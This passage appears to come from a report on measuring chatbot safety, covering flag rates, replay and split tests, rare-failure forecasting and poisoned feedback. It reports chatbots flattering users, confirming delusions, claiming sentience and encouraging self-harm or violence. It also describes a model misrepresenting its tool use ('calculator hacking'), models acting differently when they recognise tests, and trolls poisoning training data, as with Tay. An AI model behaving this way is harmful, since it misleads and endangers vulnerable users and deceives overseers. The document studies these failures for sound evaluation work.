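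Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. These figures are averages, and rates varied widely by topic. When Sharma and colleagues also counted moderate cases, they found some form of the problem in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all use, so a chatbot could lower its average just by attracting more programmers.

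Claude encouraged false beliefs most often by agreeing with the user, and it rarely made things up outright. In one group of conversations, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as evidence of a conspiracy against them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". In another, people asked what to write to someone they were dating, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and came back for the next message.

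Some conversations showed signs that the harm had happened. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some of the second group had sent a message that the chatbot drafted and regretted it immediately. Most of those who adopted false beliefs kept believing them. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always go back to tell it.

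The researchers looked at how users rated such conversations in a separate collection of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, all of which had received a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only where the user had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgments, often with signs of regret. Users seem to report this kind of harm in their feedback only once they have recognized it, and some may never recognize it.

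This doesn't prove that the harmful part is why people liked those conversations, because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But the pattern held across all topics, which makes it less likely that a few popular subjects produced it.

Dependence is even harder to see in a single reply. One group of users in the study consulted Claude dozens or hundreds of times in a conversation and asked things like "should I shower or eat first". A rater would pass any sensible answer to that question, since the answer itself is harmless. The problem is that the person needs to ask, which shows only over a whole conversation or over weeks. Sharma and colleagues could examine individual conversations but could not follow a user from one to the next.

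Heavy use isn't harmful in itself, either. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who rely on satellite navigation have lost the skill of steering by the stars but are no less able to live as they wish. An evaluator who only counts hours of use or requests for advice would classify many satisfied, healthy users as harmed.

### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short, common exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A test made of single messages would miss this failure.

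Two studies from 2026 use the conversations of people who say a chatbot harmed them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people, some of whom they found through a support group and press coverage. A language model checked each message for 28 kinds of behaviour. Its labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time on a test sample of 560 messages.

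In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that the users or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% the chatbots implied that they were sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. In response to 82 messages about violence against others, the chatbot encouraged the user in a third of cases according to one part of the paper and in 17% according to another. The lower figure may be a mistake, since it matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. The paper also gives two figures for the share of flattering or overly agreeable messages, more than 70% and more than 80%.

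These percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general. The participants came forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. The study can't establish cause either. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as others, but people already attached to a chatbot will both talk longer and hear more declarations of love.

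In the second study, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned these histories into a test. They took 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 of these participants. They gave a newer model the original text up to and including one of the user's messages, let it write the next reply, and had another model, GPT-5.1, judge that reply. They then restored the original text before moving on to the user's next message, so the newer model's own replies never affected what followed.

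Every model did better than the original chatbots on most measures, but much of this improvement comes from how the researchers chose the material. They picked passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and a second attempt at such a passage will tend to go better by chance. The original replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 86.2% of cases. GPT-4o, which had written most of them, did so in only 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. GPT-5.4's 15.6% is a large improvement even on this second figure, which is the fairer baseline. Newer models did not always do better, however, as the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3%, lower than GPT-4o.

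The model behaved worse after a longer history. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages before the passage, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of this increase could come from the model copying its earlier bad replies. But after the researchers adjusted for how often the behaviour had already occurred, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount.

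These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's October 2025 claim that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty, but the tests differ. OpenAI's published results concern requests for self-harm instructions. A model can refuse every such request while doing little to talk the user out of self-harm, so an evaluator who wants to know about both behaviors has to test each one.

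### Distress that users bring

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will talk to many people who are ill, regardless of what it says to them. OpenAI published estimates of the number of such people in October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

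The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, these shares amount to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. For suicide, the two columns aren't directly comparable, because the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

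OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare. As with rare inappropriate replies, false alarms can make up much of what a detector flags. Moore and colleagues had the same problem with their chat logs. Two researchers checked all 133 messages that the model had labelled as violent and confirmed only 82.

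Even if the figures were exact, they would measure only distress among users. The number of people a chatbot harms also depends on how often it responds badly to someone in distress, and how often a bad response leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about severe mental illness and in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not give the starting rates, so a fall of 65% could mean from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The company also gave absolute scores on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. On the mental illness set, the new version followed the guidelines in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for its predecessor. OpenAI had picked these conversations because models tend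 to fail on them, so the new version's 8% failure rate does not represent ordinary use.

The October figures don't measure whether bad responses left people worse off. The chat logs are better evidence of this because they record what happened to particular people, but they have no comparison group. Without a chatbot, some participants might still have developed delusions, and others might have recovered sooner.

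Confusing distress with harm can also make a good chatbot look bad. If people learn that a chatbot responds kindly, more of them will tell it about their troubles, and the share of users who show signs of distress will rise. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of vulnerability become more common in Claude's feedback data during 2025, and could not tell whether the users had changed or merely become more open.

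### Estimating rare failures before release

Before release there are no users to count, and the worst failures may never appear in a test. An evaluator who sees no failures can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, as with a posted reply that can't be reproduced. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure probability p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 5% for p.

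After 3,000 test replies without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. A chatbot that gives a million replies a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the evaluator would need three million test replies without a failure.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not show up in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and also recommends checking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for side effects. Both checks apply to chatbots. If the raters would recognize only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the 3,000 replies come from 300 conversations, it is safer to treat them as 300 trials, which gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of conversations with a failure.

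According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators advise in their guidance against using the number of spontaneous reports to decide how common a side effect is, and prefer the rule of three. Those reports are very like a chatbot's flags. The rule gives an upper limit, so a side effect nobody saw in a small trial can appear more common than it is. An evaluator shouldn't present that limit as an estimate.

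Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a clean test by measuring how close each prompt came to failing. Two prompts may both have produced a refusal, though one had a 1 in 100 chance of producing something dangerous and the other a 1 in 10 million chance. Their method works as follows:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability that the model will produce the harmful behaviour, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful text.
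2. Rank the prompts and keep the ten with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a line that relates how rare such a prompt is to its score, −log(−log p), where p is the probability from the first step.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

To illustrate the line with invented numbers, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last prompt would fail about once in 60 attempts, though the test of 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures.

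Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is precise enough to separate a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to compare two similar chatbots. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

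Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful text, which a developer can calculate directly from the model. But real harm can be worded in many ways, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. However, this method took at least a million replies, which few outsiders could pay for.

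The forecasts covered at most a thousand times the scale of the test, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts after release as before. That assumption is less likely to hold for a chatbot that learns, because its prompts include memories that don't exist yet on the day of the test. The method also works only for harms that a rater can recognize in one reply, so it can't forecast dependence.

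### What to report beside a flag rate

Each of these measures covers something that flags miss, and each has a price.

| Measure | What it adds | Privacy limit | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inappropriate replies at each level of severity | Separates rudeness from danger | Raters read private conversations | Severe replies are rare, so the sample must be large |
| Share of conversations and of weekly users affected, with the number of bad replies each received | Shows whether a few people receive most of them | The evaluator has to link one person's conversations | Raters have to read whole conversations |
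| Rate of flattery, reinforced delusions and dependence | Includes harms that users like | A model can do most of the reading, but people must check some of it | Checking rare labels takes many human hours |
| Share of users in distress, and share of replies to them that fall short | Separates what users bring from what the chatbot does | This is health information | Clinicians are expensive and often disagree |
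| Failure rate at several conversation lengths | Reveals safeguards that wear off | Long logs are very hard to make anonymous | Every test has to process the whole history |
| Interviews with users some weeks later | Shows whether people acted on a reply or regretted it | Users must consent and stay reachable | Slow, with small samples |
| Upper limit or forecast for dangerous failures | Covers what no test has yet shown | Few problems with invented prompts, more with real ones | Thousands to millions of replies |

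The limit on long logs seriously affects outside researchers. For *DelusionEval*, software removed names and other identifying details, and eight team members then checked the passages by hand. They could check 20 messages at a time but not hundreds, so they released the short passages but not the longer histories. Other teams can therefore repeat the main test, but not the one that showed the effect of length. OpenAI has described evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. These avoid exposing anyone's messages but depend on how well the simulated user resembles a real one.

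An evaluator with a small budget can cover the first three rows by sampling whole conversations at random instead of single replies. Five hundred conversations of BlenderBot 3's length would contain about 6,000 replies. The evaluator could read them once and judge how severe the bad replies were, how they clustered, and whether the bot flattered the user throughout a conversation. The estimated rate of bad replies would be less precise than one from 6,000 replies drawn separately.

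## Comparing the chatbot with its predecessor

To tell whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one, an evaluator has to estimate how the old version would have answered the people who used the new one. Comparing the two versions' annotated rates isn't enough, even if both rates are accurate. Suppose raters judge 1.1% of the old version's replies inappropriate in August and 0.8% of the new version's in November. The update may have caused the drop, or the people who used the bot in November may have been more polite.

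She can choose between four designs. The table starts with the one that gives the weakest evidence of cause.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published rates from different periods | Often only the feedback buttons | Changes in the users, the news, the website and the safety filter |
| Replay test, in which both versions answer the same recorded conversation openings and raters judge the replies | Everything up to the reply | Where each version would have led the conversation |
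| New conversations with paid raters | The instructions, the dates and the pool of raters | How people behave when they chat by choice |
| Live split test, in which the developer assigns users at random to the two versions during the same period | The mix of users and events in the outside world | Rare harms, unless the test is very large |

This order applies to claims about whole conversations. For claims about the next reply alone, few tests are better than a replay test, because both versions receive the same input.

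### Rates from different periods

Meta tested two sizes of BlenderBot 3 on its public site before the launch. Users flagged 0.04% of the 15,088 replies from the 3-billion-parameter model as rude or inappropriate (about 6 replies), and 0.16% of the 9,197 replies from the 175-billion-parameter model (about 15). The 95% intervals are 0.02% to 0.09% and 0.10% to 0.27%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference if the replies were independent. However, Meta collected the two sets at different times and warned that they might not be comparable, so these rates don't establish that the large model was four times as rude.

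Meta's tests of the two models without the site's filter don't support that conclusion either. Automatic tools marked 5.0% of the small model's replies to harmless openings as unsafe, but only 1.1% of the large model's. When the openings were both adversarial and unsafe, the small model had the lower rate, 21.7% compared with 27.8% for the large one. Which model looked ruder could therefore depend on who was chatting with it.

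BlenderBot 3's annotated rates of 0.59% in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones show how strong this effect can be. The overall rate is 0.77% if 10% of the replies come from adversarial conversations, and almost twice as high, 1.5%, if half of them do, even though the bot hasn't changed. BlenderBot 3's mix of users shifted toward adversarial users after the launch.

An evaluator can correct for a known shift by reweighting. She calculates a separate rate for each kind of conversation and then combines the rates using the same mix for both versions:

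Adjusted rate = w × adversarial rate + (1 − w) × standard rate

Here w is the share of replies in the chosen mix that come from adversarial conversations. The figures below for the new version are invented.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inappropriate in standard conversations | 0.59% | 0.40% |
| Inappropriate in adversarial conversations | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial share of replies | 10% | 50% |
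| Unadjusted rate | 0.77% | 1.10% |
| Adjusted rate, with w = 10% | 0.77% | 0.54% |

The new version does better than its predecessor with both hostile and non-hostile users, but its unadjusted rate of bad responses is higher because it talked to more hostile users. The improvement shows up when the results are reweighted to give both versions the same mix of users.

Reweighting corrects only for differences that the evaluator has measured. Two groups of adversarial users may still differ if one asks about elections and the other about film stars. The evaluator also has to sort the conversations by something the bot cannot influence. Xu and colleagues counted unsafe messages across the whole conversation, so a ruder version could provoke its users and push more conversations into the adversarial group, and reweighting would then hide part of the harm. Sorting by the user's first message avoids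 this, though it misses people who turn hostile later without being provoked by the bot.

Rates can also drift while the model stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates moved most. Edits to the system prompt may explain some of the drift, but in a simple before-and-after comparison it would have looked like an effect of the new model.

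### Replaying recorded conversations

In a replay test, the evaluator takes a random sample of recorded conversations and cuts each one off after a message from the user. If the input included memories, she also has to restore them from a snapshot. Both versions then write the next reply, and raters judge the two replies without knowing which version wrote which. Because both versions answer the same difficult messages, much of the variance between prompts cancels out.

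The test stops after one reply, so it misses how that reply affects the rest of the conversation. Suppose a user insults the bot. The old version changes the subject, and the new one asks what has upset him. Raters may find both replies acceptable, but one could calm him down and the other could start a quarrel. The bot's side of the recording also comes from the old version, so the new version may have to answer the tenth message of a quarrel that it would have ended at the third.

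Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well replays predict a model's behaviour after release. For each replay, they took a conversation with an earlier model and had the candidate model write the next reply. A language model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers ran the same check on the new model's real conversations.

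The replays were good at predicting the direction of large changes. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts did so in 7. The replays were less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

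The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A faithful replay would have shown each behavior at the same rate as the real replies, but the rates differed, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

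An evaluator can run the same check before she compares two versions. If the old version misbehaves more often in a replay of its own conversations than it did in real use, something in the setup is wrong, such as a missing instruction or a tool that works differently.

Tools make the comparison particularly difficult because a recording contains no result for a search that the old version never made. In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another language model to supply the missing results. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judging model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when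 the simulator had none of these aids.

Replays have an advantage over invented prompts because they are harder to recognize as tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified as tests 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several more turns and found that this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This suggests that one reply is often enough to estimate an average rate. The finding is weaker evidence about harms that develop slowly, such as dependence.

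Outsiders can rarely run replays of this quality because user conversations are private and labs usually can't share them, as OpenAI explains in a blog post published with the study. As a substitute, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right about which of two models was better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use them to detect a large difference between models, but not a small one.

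### The replay test of BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues used a replay test to compare BlenderBot 3 with its retrained successor, BlenderBot 3x. They randomly sampled 213 recorded conversations that had been safe up to the point where they were cut off. Paid raters judged the replies from BlenderBot 3 and from BlenderBot 3x after each of three rounds of training.

| | Good | Inappropriate | Off-topic | Nonsensical |
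|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| BlenderBot 3x, round 1 | 88.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| BlenderBot 3x, round 2 | 90.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| BlenderBot 3x, round 3 | 94.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The gain in good replies is convincing. Even if each conversation counts as only one observation, the 95% interval for the gain of 9.1 points runs from about 3 to 15. The researchers chose the model from the third round because it did best on these same conversations, so its score is probably a little too high. But the score rose in every round, so a lucky third result is unlikely to explain the gain.

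The fall in inappropriate replies is much less certain. One of the shares in the full results is 0.2%, so the raters must have judged more than 400 replies. If they judged 500, the fall from 1.3% to 0.4% was from six or seven replies to two.

The sample also left out the adversarial exchanges in which the bot did worst. This matters because a better score in safe conversations doesn't guarantee better behaviour in hostile ones. In an experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues replayed conversations at four levels of provocation and scored the replies with classifiers. Training on good and bad replies raised the overall quality score from 83.3% to 90.4%, but in the most adversarial conversations the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Additional training aimed at safety raised that share to 99.8%.

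### New conversations with paid raters

To find out how each version affects the course of a conversation, an evaluator can pay people to chat with the two versions. If she assigns the raters to versions at random and collects all the conversations on the same days, any difference in scores comes from the versions or from chance. The difference may still not apply to ordinary users, because the raters are doing a job and following instructions.

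The result also depends on how she asks for their opinion. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five methods. Raters played a character with a given personality, and each conversation began with "Hi!" and lasted six messages per side. In one method, the rater saw two possible replies at every turn and picked the better one. In two others, raters read a pair of complete conversations, either between a person and a bot or between a bot and itself. In the other two, a rater chatted with one bot and scored either each reply or the whole conversation.

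Smith and colleagues used these methods to compare an early, 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three similar models. The table shows BlenderBot's win rate on the question of which bot the rater would prefer for a long conversation. For methods that score one bot at a time, they calculated how often BlenderBot's scores would beat the other model's.

| Compared with | Pairs of replies | Pairs of conversations with people | Pairs of self-chats | One bot, each reply | One bot, whole conversation |
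|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The same model with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| A model with 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| A model without training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best at detecting all three differences. Raters noticed longer replies more easily when they saw both bots side by side, but they noticed replies that made little sense most easily while having the conversation themselves. The 93% figure is also partly due to the scoring rule, which gave each conversation to the bot that won more turns. Counting every turn separately lowers the figure to 82%. A developer who announces that raters preferred a new version 93% of the time should therefore explain how the raters compared the versions and how the evaluator counted the wins.

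The result also depends on which reply raters judge. When raters chose between single replies, they preferred the 2.7-billion-parameter model's first reply to the 90-million-parameter model's only 26% of the time, perhaps because the smaller model more often began with a greeting. They preferred the larger model's second reply 56% of the time and its sixth 62% of the time. A replay test that used only the start of each conversation would have made the larger model look much worse than it was.

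When Smith and colleagues collected scores for one bot at a time, the scores varied a lot from day to day, perhaps because different raters were working. They therefore had all four bots rated at the same time. A developer who compares this month's score for a new version with last year's score for the old one may be measuring a change in the raters.

### Was BlenderBot 3 better than BlenderBot 2?

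In its launch announcement, Meta made three numerical claims about the improvement over BlenderBot 2, all based on human judgments. Readers can check them against the technical report.

| Announcement | Technical report | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 31% better overall rating on conversational tasks | Mean rating rose from 3.09 to 4.08, or 32% | Close |
| Twice as knowledgeable | Share of knowledgeable replies rose from 22.9% to 46.4% | Yes |
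| Factually incorrect 47% less of the time | Share of factually incorrect replies fell from 3.1% to 2.1%, or 32% | No |

The first claim appears to come from a different test from the other two, one in which raters chose a task and asked the bot to help them with it over several messages. In the test that measured knowledge and factual errors, raters had short, general conversations of 15 messages. The overall rating rose there too, but only from 4.11 to 4.45, or 8%, a smaller gain than the one given in the announcement.

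BlenderBot 3 also had an advantage in the task test because Meta had trained it on conversations about similar tasks, with human feedback on each step. When the researchers trained BlenderBot 2 on the same type of feedback, its rating rose from 3.09 to 3.35. BlenderBot 3's gain over that version falls to 22%. The original comparison is fair for the two released products, but it is a poor guide to how much of the improvement came from the new design or from the much larger model.

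Percentage changes in ratings are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale starts. If the raters used a scale from 1 to 5, renumbering it from 0 to 4 would leave their opinions unchanged, but the means would become 2.09 and 3.08, a gain of almost half. The rise of 0.99 points is the same on both scales, so it is a better figure to report.

Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives a source for the 47%. It may come from dividing the fall of one point by the new rate of 2.1% instead of the old rate of 3.1%. That gives 48%, and rounding could account for the remaining point, but this is only a guess. Even with the correct percentage, the difference between the bots is uncertain. Each gave about 800 replies, so the old bot made roughly 25 errors and the new one roughly 17, and the technical report does not mark the difference as statistically significant.

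The announcement did not mention that, in the short conversations, the share of replies that raters found engaging fell from 92.5% to 88.1%. The table marks this drop as significant, though its legend describes all such marks as improvements. The share of replies that were both knowledgeable and engaging rose from 22.4% to 39.0%, so the bot seems to have become more informative but somewhat less engaging.

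There is even less evidence that BlenderBot 3 was politer. The announcement gave a flag rate of 0.16% for BlenderBot 3 but none for BlenderBot 2. It also claimed that the raw model was as safe as BlenderBot 2, but the technical report left BlenderBot 2 out of its main tests of unsafe replies because that model had safety measures built into its training.

### Live split tests

A live split test removes most of these doubts. The developer randomly assigns each user to the old or the new version, so both groups contain a similar mix of curious, lonely and hostile people during the same weeks. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the version, even if it appears only after several messages or days.

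Xu and colleagues also compared BlenderBot 3 and 3x on the public site, over a total of 957 conversations. They do not say that they assigned users at random, so this may not have been a true split test. Both bots used the improved safety classifier, so the comparison is between the models and does not measure the classifier's benefit.

Users gave a thumbs up to 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's replies and 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's. They flagged 0.15% of BlenderBot 3's replies as inappropriate and 0.07% of BlenderBot 3x's. If each bot had half of the 957 conversations and gave 12 replies in each, that is about 9 flags for BlenderBot 3 and 4 for BlenderBot 3x. If both bots were equally likely to be flagged, 13 flags would split at least this unevenly about 27% of the time, so there are too few conversations to tell whether the new version is less likely to be flagged.

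Other results from the site are similarly unstable. Users flagged more of BlenderBot 3x's replies as nonsensical (0.52%, up from 0.38%), although raters in the replay test had found less nonsense. BlenderBot 3's flag rate was 0.15%, higher than the 0.10% from the main deployment, even though it still had the old, weaker filter then. Chance or a different mix of users could explain the increase.

### How many replies a comparison needs

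Before starting, an evaluator should decide how small a difference she wants to detect. For two independent groups of replies, the usual formula for the number needed from each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The value 1.96 limits the chance of detecting a difference to 5% when the versions are equally good, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

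But replies from the same conversation aren't independent. The evaluator allows for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of replies per conversation and r is their correlation. Twelve replies from one conversation provide as much information as twelve from separate conversations if r is 0, but only as much as a single reply if r is 1, because all twelve are then good or bad together.

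| Fall to detect | Independent replies per version | Replies per version with m = 12, r = 0.05 | Conversations per version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag rate from 0.16% to 0.08% | 29,000 | 46,000 | 3,800 |
| Annotated rate from 1.3% to 0.65% | 3,600 | 5,600 | 460 |

The 957 conversations with the two BlenderBots (about 480 each, if evenly divided) are roughly an eighth of the number required in the first row.

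The value r = 0.05 is only an illustration, and an evaluator should estimate r from her own data. For BlenderBot 3, the difference between standard and adversarial conversations alone produces a correlation of about 0.006. The true value is probably higher, because some conversations within each group are much worse than others. If the same people return many times, she should also account for the correlation between one person's conversations.

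The table shows that human ratings need only about an eighth as many replies as flags do, but people have to read those replies. Ratings are still safer when a new version changes how people use the buttons. Users flag only a few percent of inappropriate replies, so if a friendlier version made them slightly more forgiving, the flag rate could halve even if the chatbot gave just as many inappropriate replies.

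### Showing that a new version is no worse

Often a developer has improved a chatbot's knowledge and only wants to make sure that it hasn't become ruder. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish this, because a very small test will rarely find a difference even when it exists.

Before the test, the developer sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in harm she is willing to accept. The new version passes only if the whole 95% interval for the increase lies below the margin.

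Suppose the margin is 0.2 percentage points. Raters judge 10,000 independent replies from each version and find that 1.00% of the old version's replies are inappropriate, compared with 1.05% of the new version's. The increase of 0.05 points is far from statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.23 to +0.33 points. The new version fails because the data are consistent with an increase of 0.3 points, which exceeds the margin. If both versions had a true rate of 1%, the evaluator would need about 39,000 independent replies from each to have an 80% chance of passing the new one.

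Statistics can't determine the margin, and each kind of harm needs its own because harms differ so much in severity. Small losses can also add up. Five updates could each raise the rate by 0.15 points, stay within the margin every time, and leave the chatbot 0.75 points worse. To prevent this, the developer can compare every new version with one fixed older snapshot as well as with its predecessor.

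### Leakage between versions

A learning chatbot can spoil a split test by passing information from one version to the other. Suppose both versions use the same memory store, and the new one tends to record false notes about users. When a returning user gets the old version, that version reads the notes and makes the same mistakes. The old version's error rate rises and the difference between the two shrinks, so the new version looks safer than it is.

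Shared training data also make the two versions more alike. If the developer retrains both on everyone's conversations during the test, each version learns from the other's users, and good and bad habits spread between them. Even separate stores and training sets don't stop all leakage, because users of one version can post its replies online, where the other may find them in a search.

To limit the problem, the developer should assign each person, rather than each message, to one version for the whole test. Each version should start from an identical copy of the user's memories and write only to its own copy. Retraining should either use separate data for each version or wait until the test is over.

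Leakage can also inflate the results of a replay test, because a new version that has trained on the replayed conversations may do better on them than it would with new users. Xu and colleagues took their 213 conversations from data that they had not used to train their reward model, the classifier that labelled replies as good or bad. They do not say whether BlenderBot 3x itself had trained on them. Using conversations recorded after the training data were complete would have ruled this out.

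## Checking each update when user feedback is also training data

Comparing a new version with its predecessor is harder when the developer trained the new version on the same kind of feedback used to evaluate it. A chatbot trained to avoid flags may get fewer because it behaves better, or because its bad replies are harder to notice or more appealing to users. For example, it may have learned to insult only people its users dislike. The developer can't tell which happened from the flag rate alone.

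### Users who teach the wrong thing

Some users mislead a chatbot on purpose. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, and it was soon posting its own. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack. It's unclear how much of Tay's behavior was learned. Tay posted many of the worst tweets because users told it to "repeat after me", and it isn't publicly known whether Microsoft had built in that ability. Other tweets, such as Tay's claim that the Holocaust "was made up", were not simple echoes.

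Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, measured how much damage malicious feedback can do. They trained a small classifier, not a chatbot, to label messages as safe or unsafe, using 200 messages split among simulated users with about ten each. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The error rates below give equal weight to safe and unsafe messages, so guessing would produce a 50% error rate.

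| Training data | Error rate |
|---|---:|
| Helpers only | 4% |
| Half trolls, no filtering | 31% |
| Half trolls, after removing suspicious users | 23% |
| Half trolls, after removing suspicious messages | 19% |
| Half trolls, after removing both | 12% |
| Half trolls, after perfect removal of the bad data | 8% |

Perfect removal still doubles the error rate of the helpers-only classifier, because it leaves fewer messages to learn from.

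To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and compared its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. A single disagreement is weak evidence that a label is wrong, because the preliminary classifier has also learned from the trolls' labels. If it is right 75% of the time, removing every label it disagrees with would catch 75% of the wrong labels but also discard 25% of the correct ones.

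Looking at all ten of a user's labels together separates helpers from trolls much better. A helper would disagree with the same classifier on 25% of messages and a troll on 65%. Removing everyone with at least five disagreements out of ten would catch about 90% of the trolls and lose about 8% of the helpers, provided the classifier's errors are independent. Removing whole users also throws away the fifth of a troll's labels that are correct, which helps explain why the best method in the table removes only the worst users and then filters the remaining messages one by one.

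None of the filters helped against trolls who wrote only hard-to-recognize unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. The error rate was 21% without filtering, and most filters raised it to between 28% and 38%. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the preliminary classifier often labelled them safe too.

Filters of this kind can also remove honest people. If members of a minority recognize an insult that the classifier misses, their labels will repeatedly differ from its output. A developer should therefore have raters read a sample of what the filter discards.

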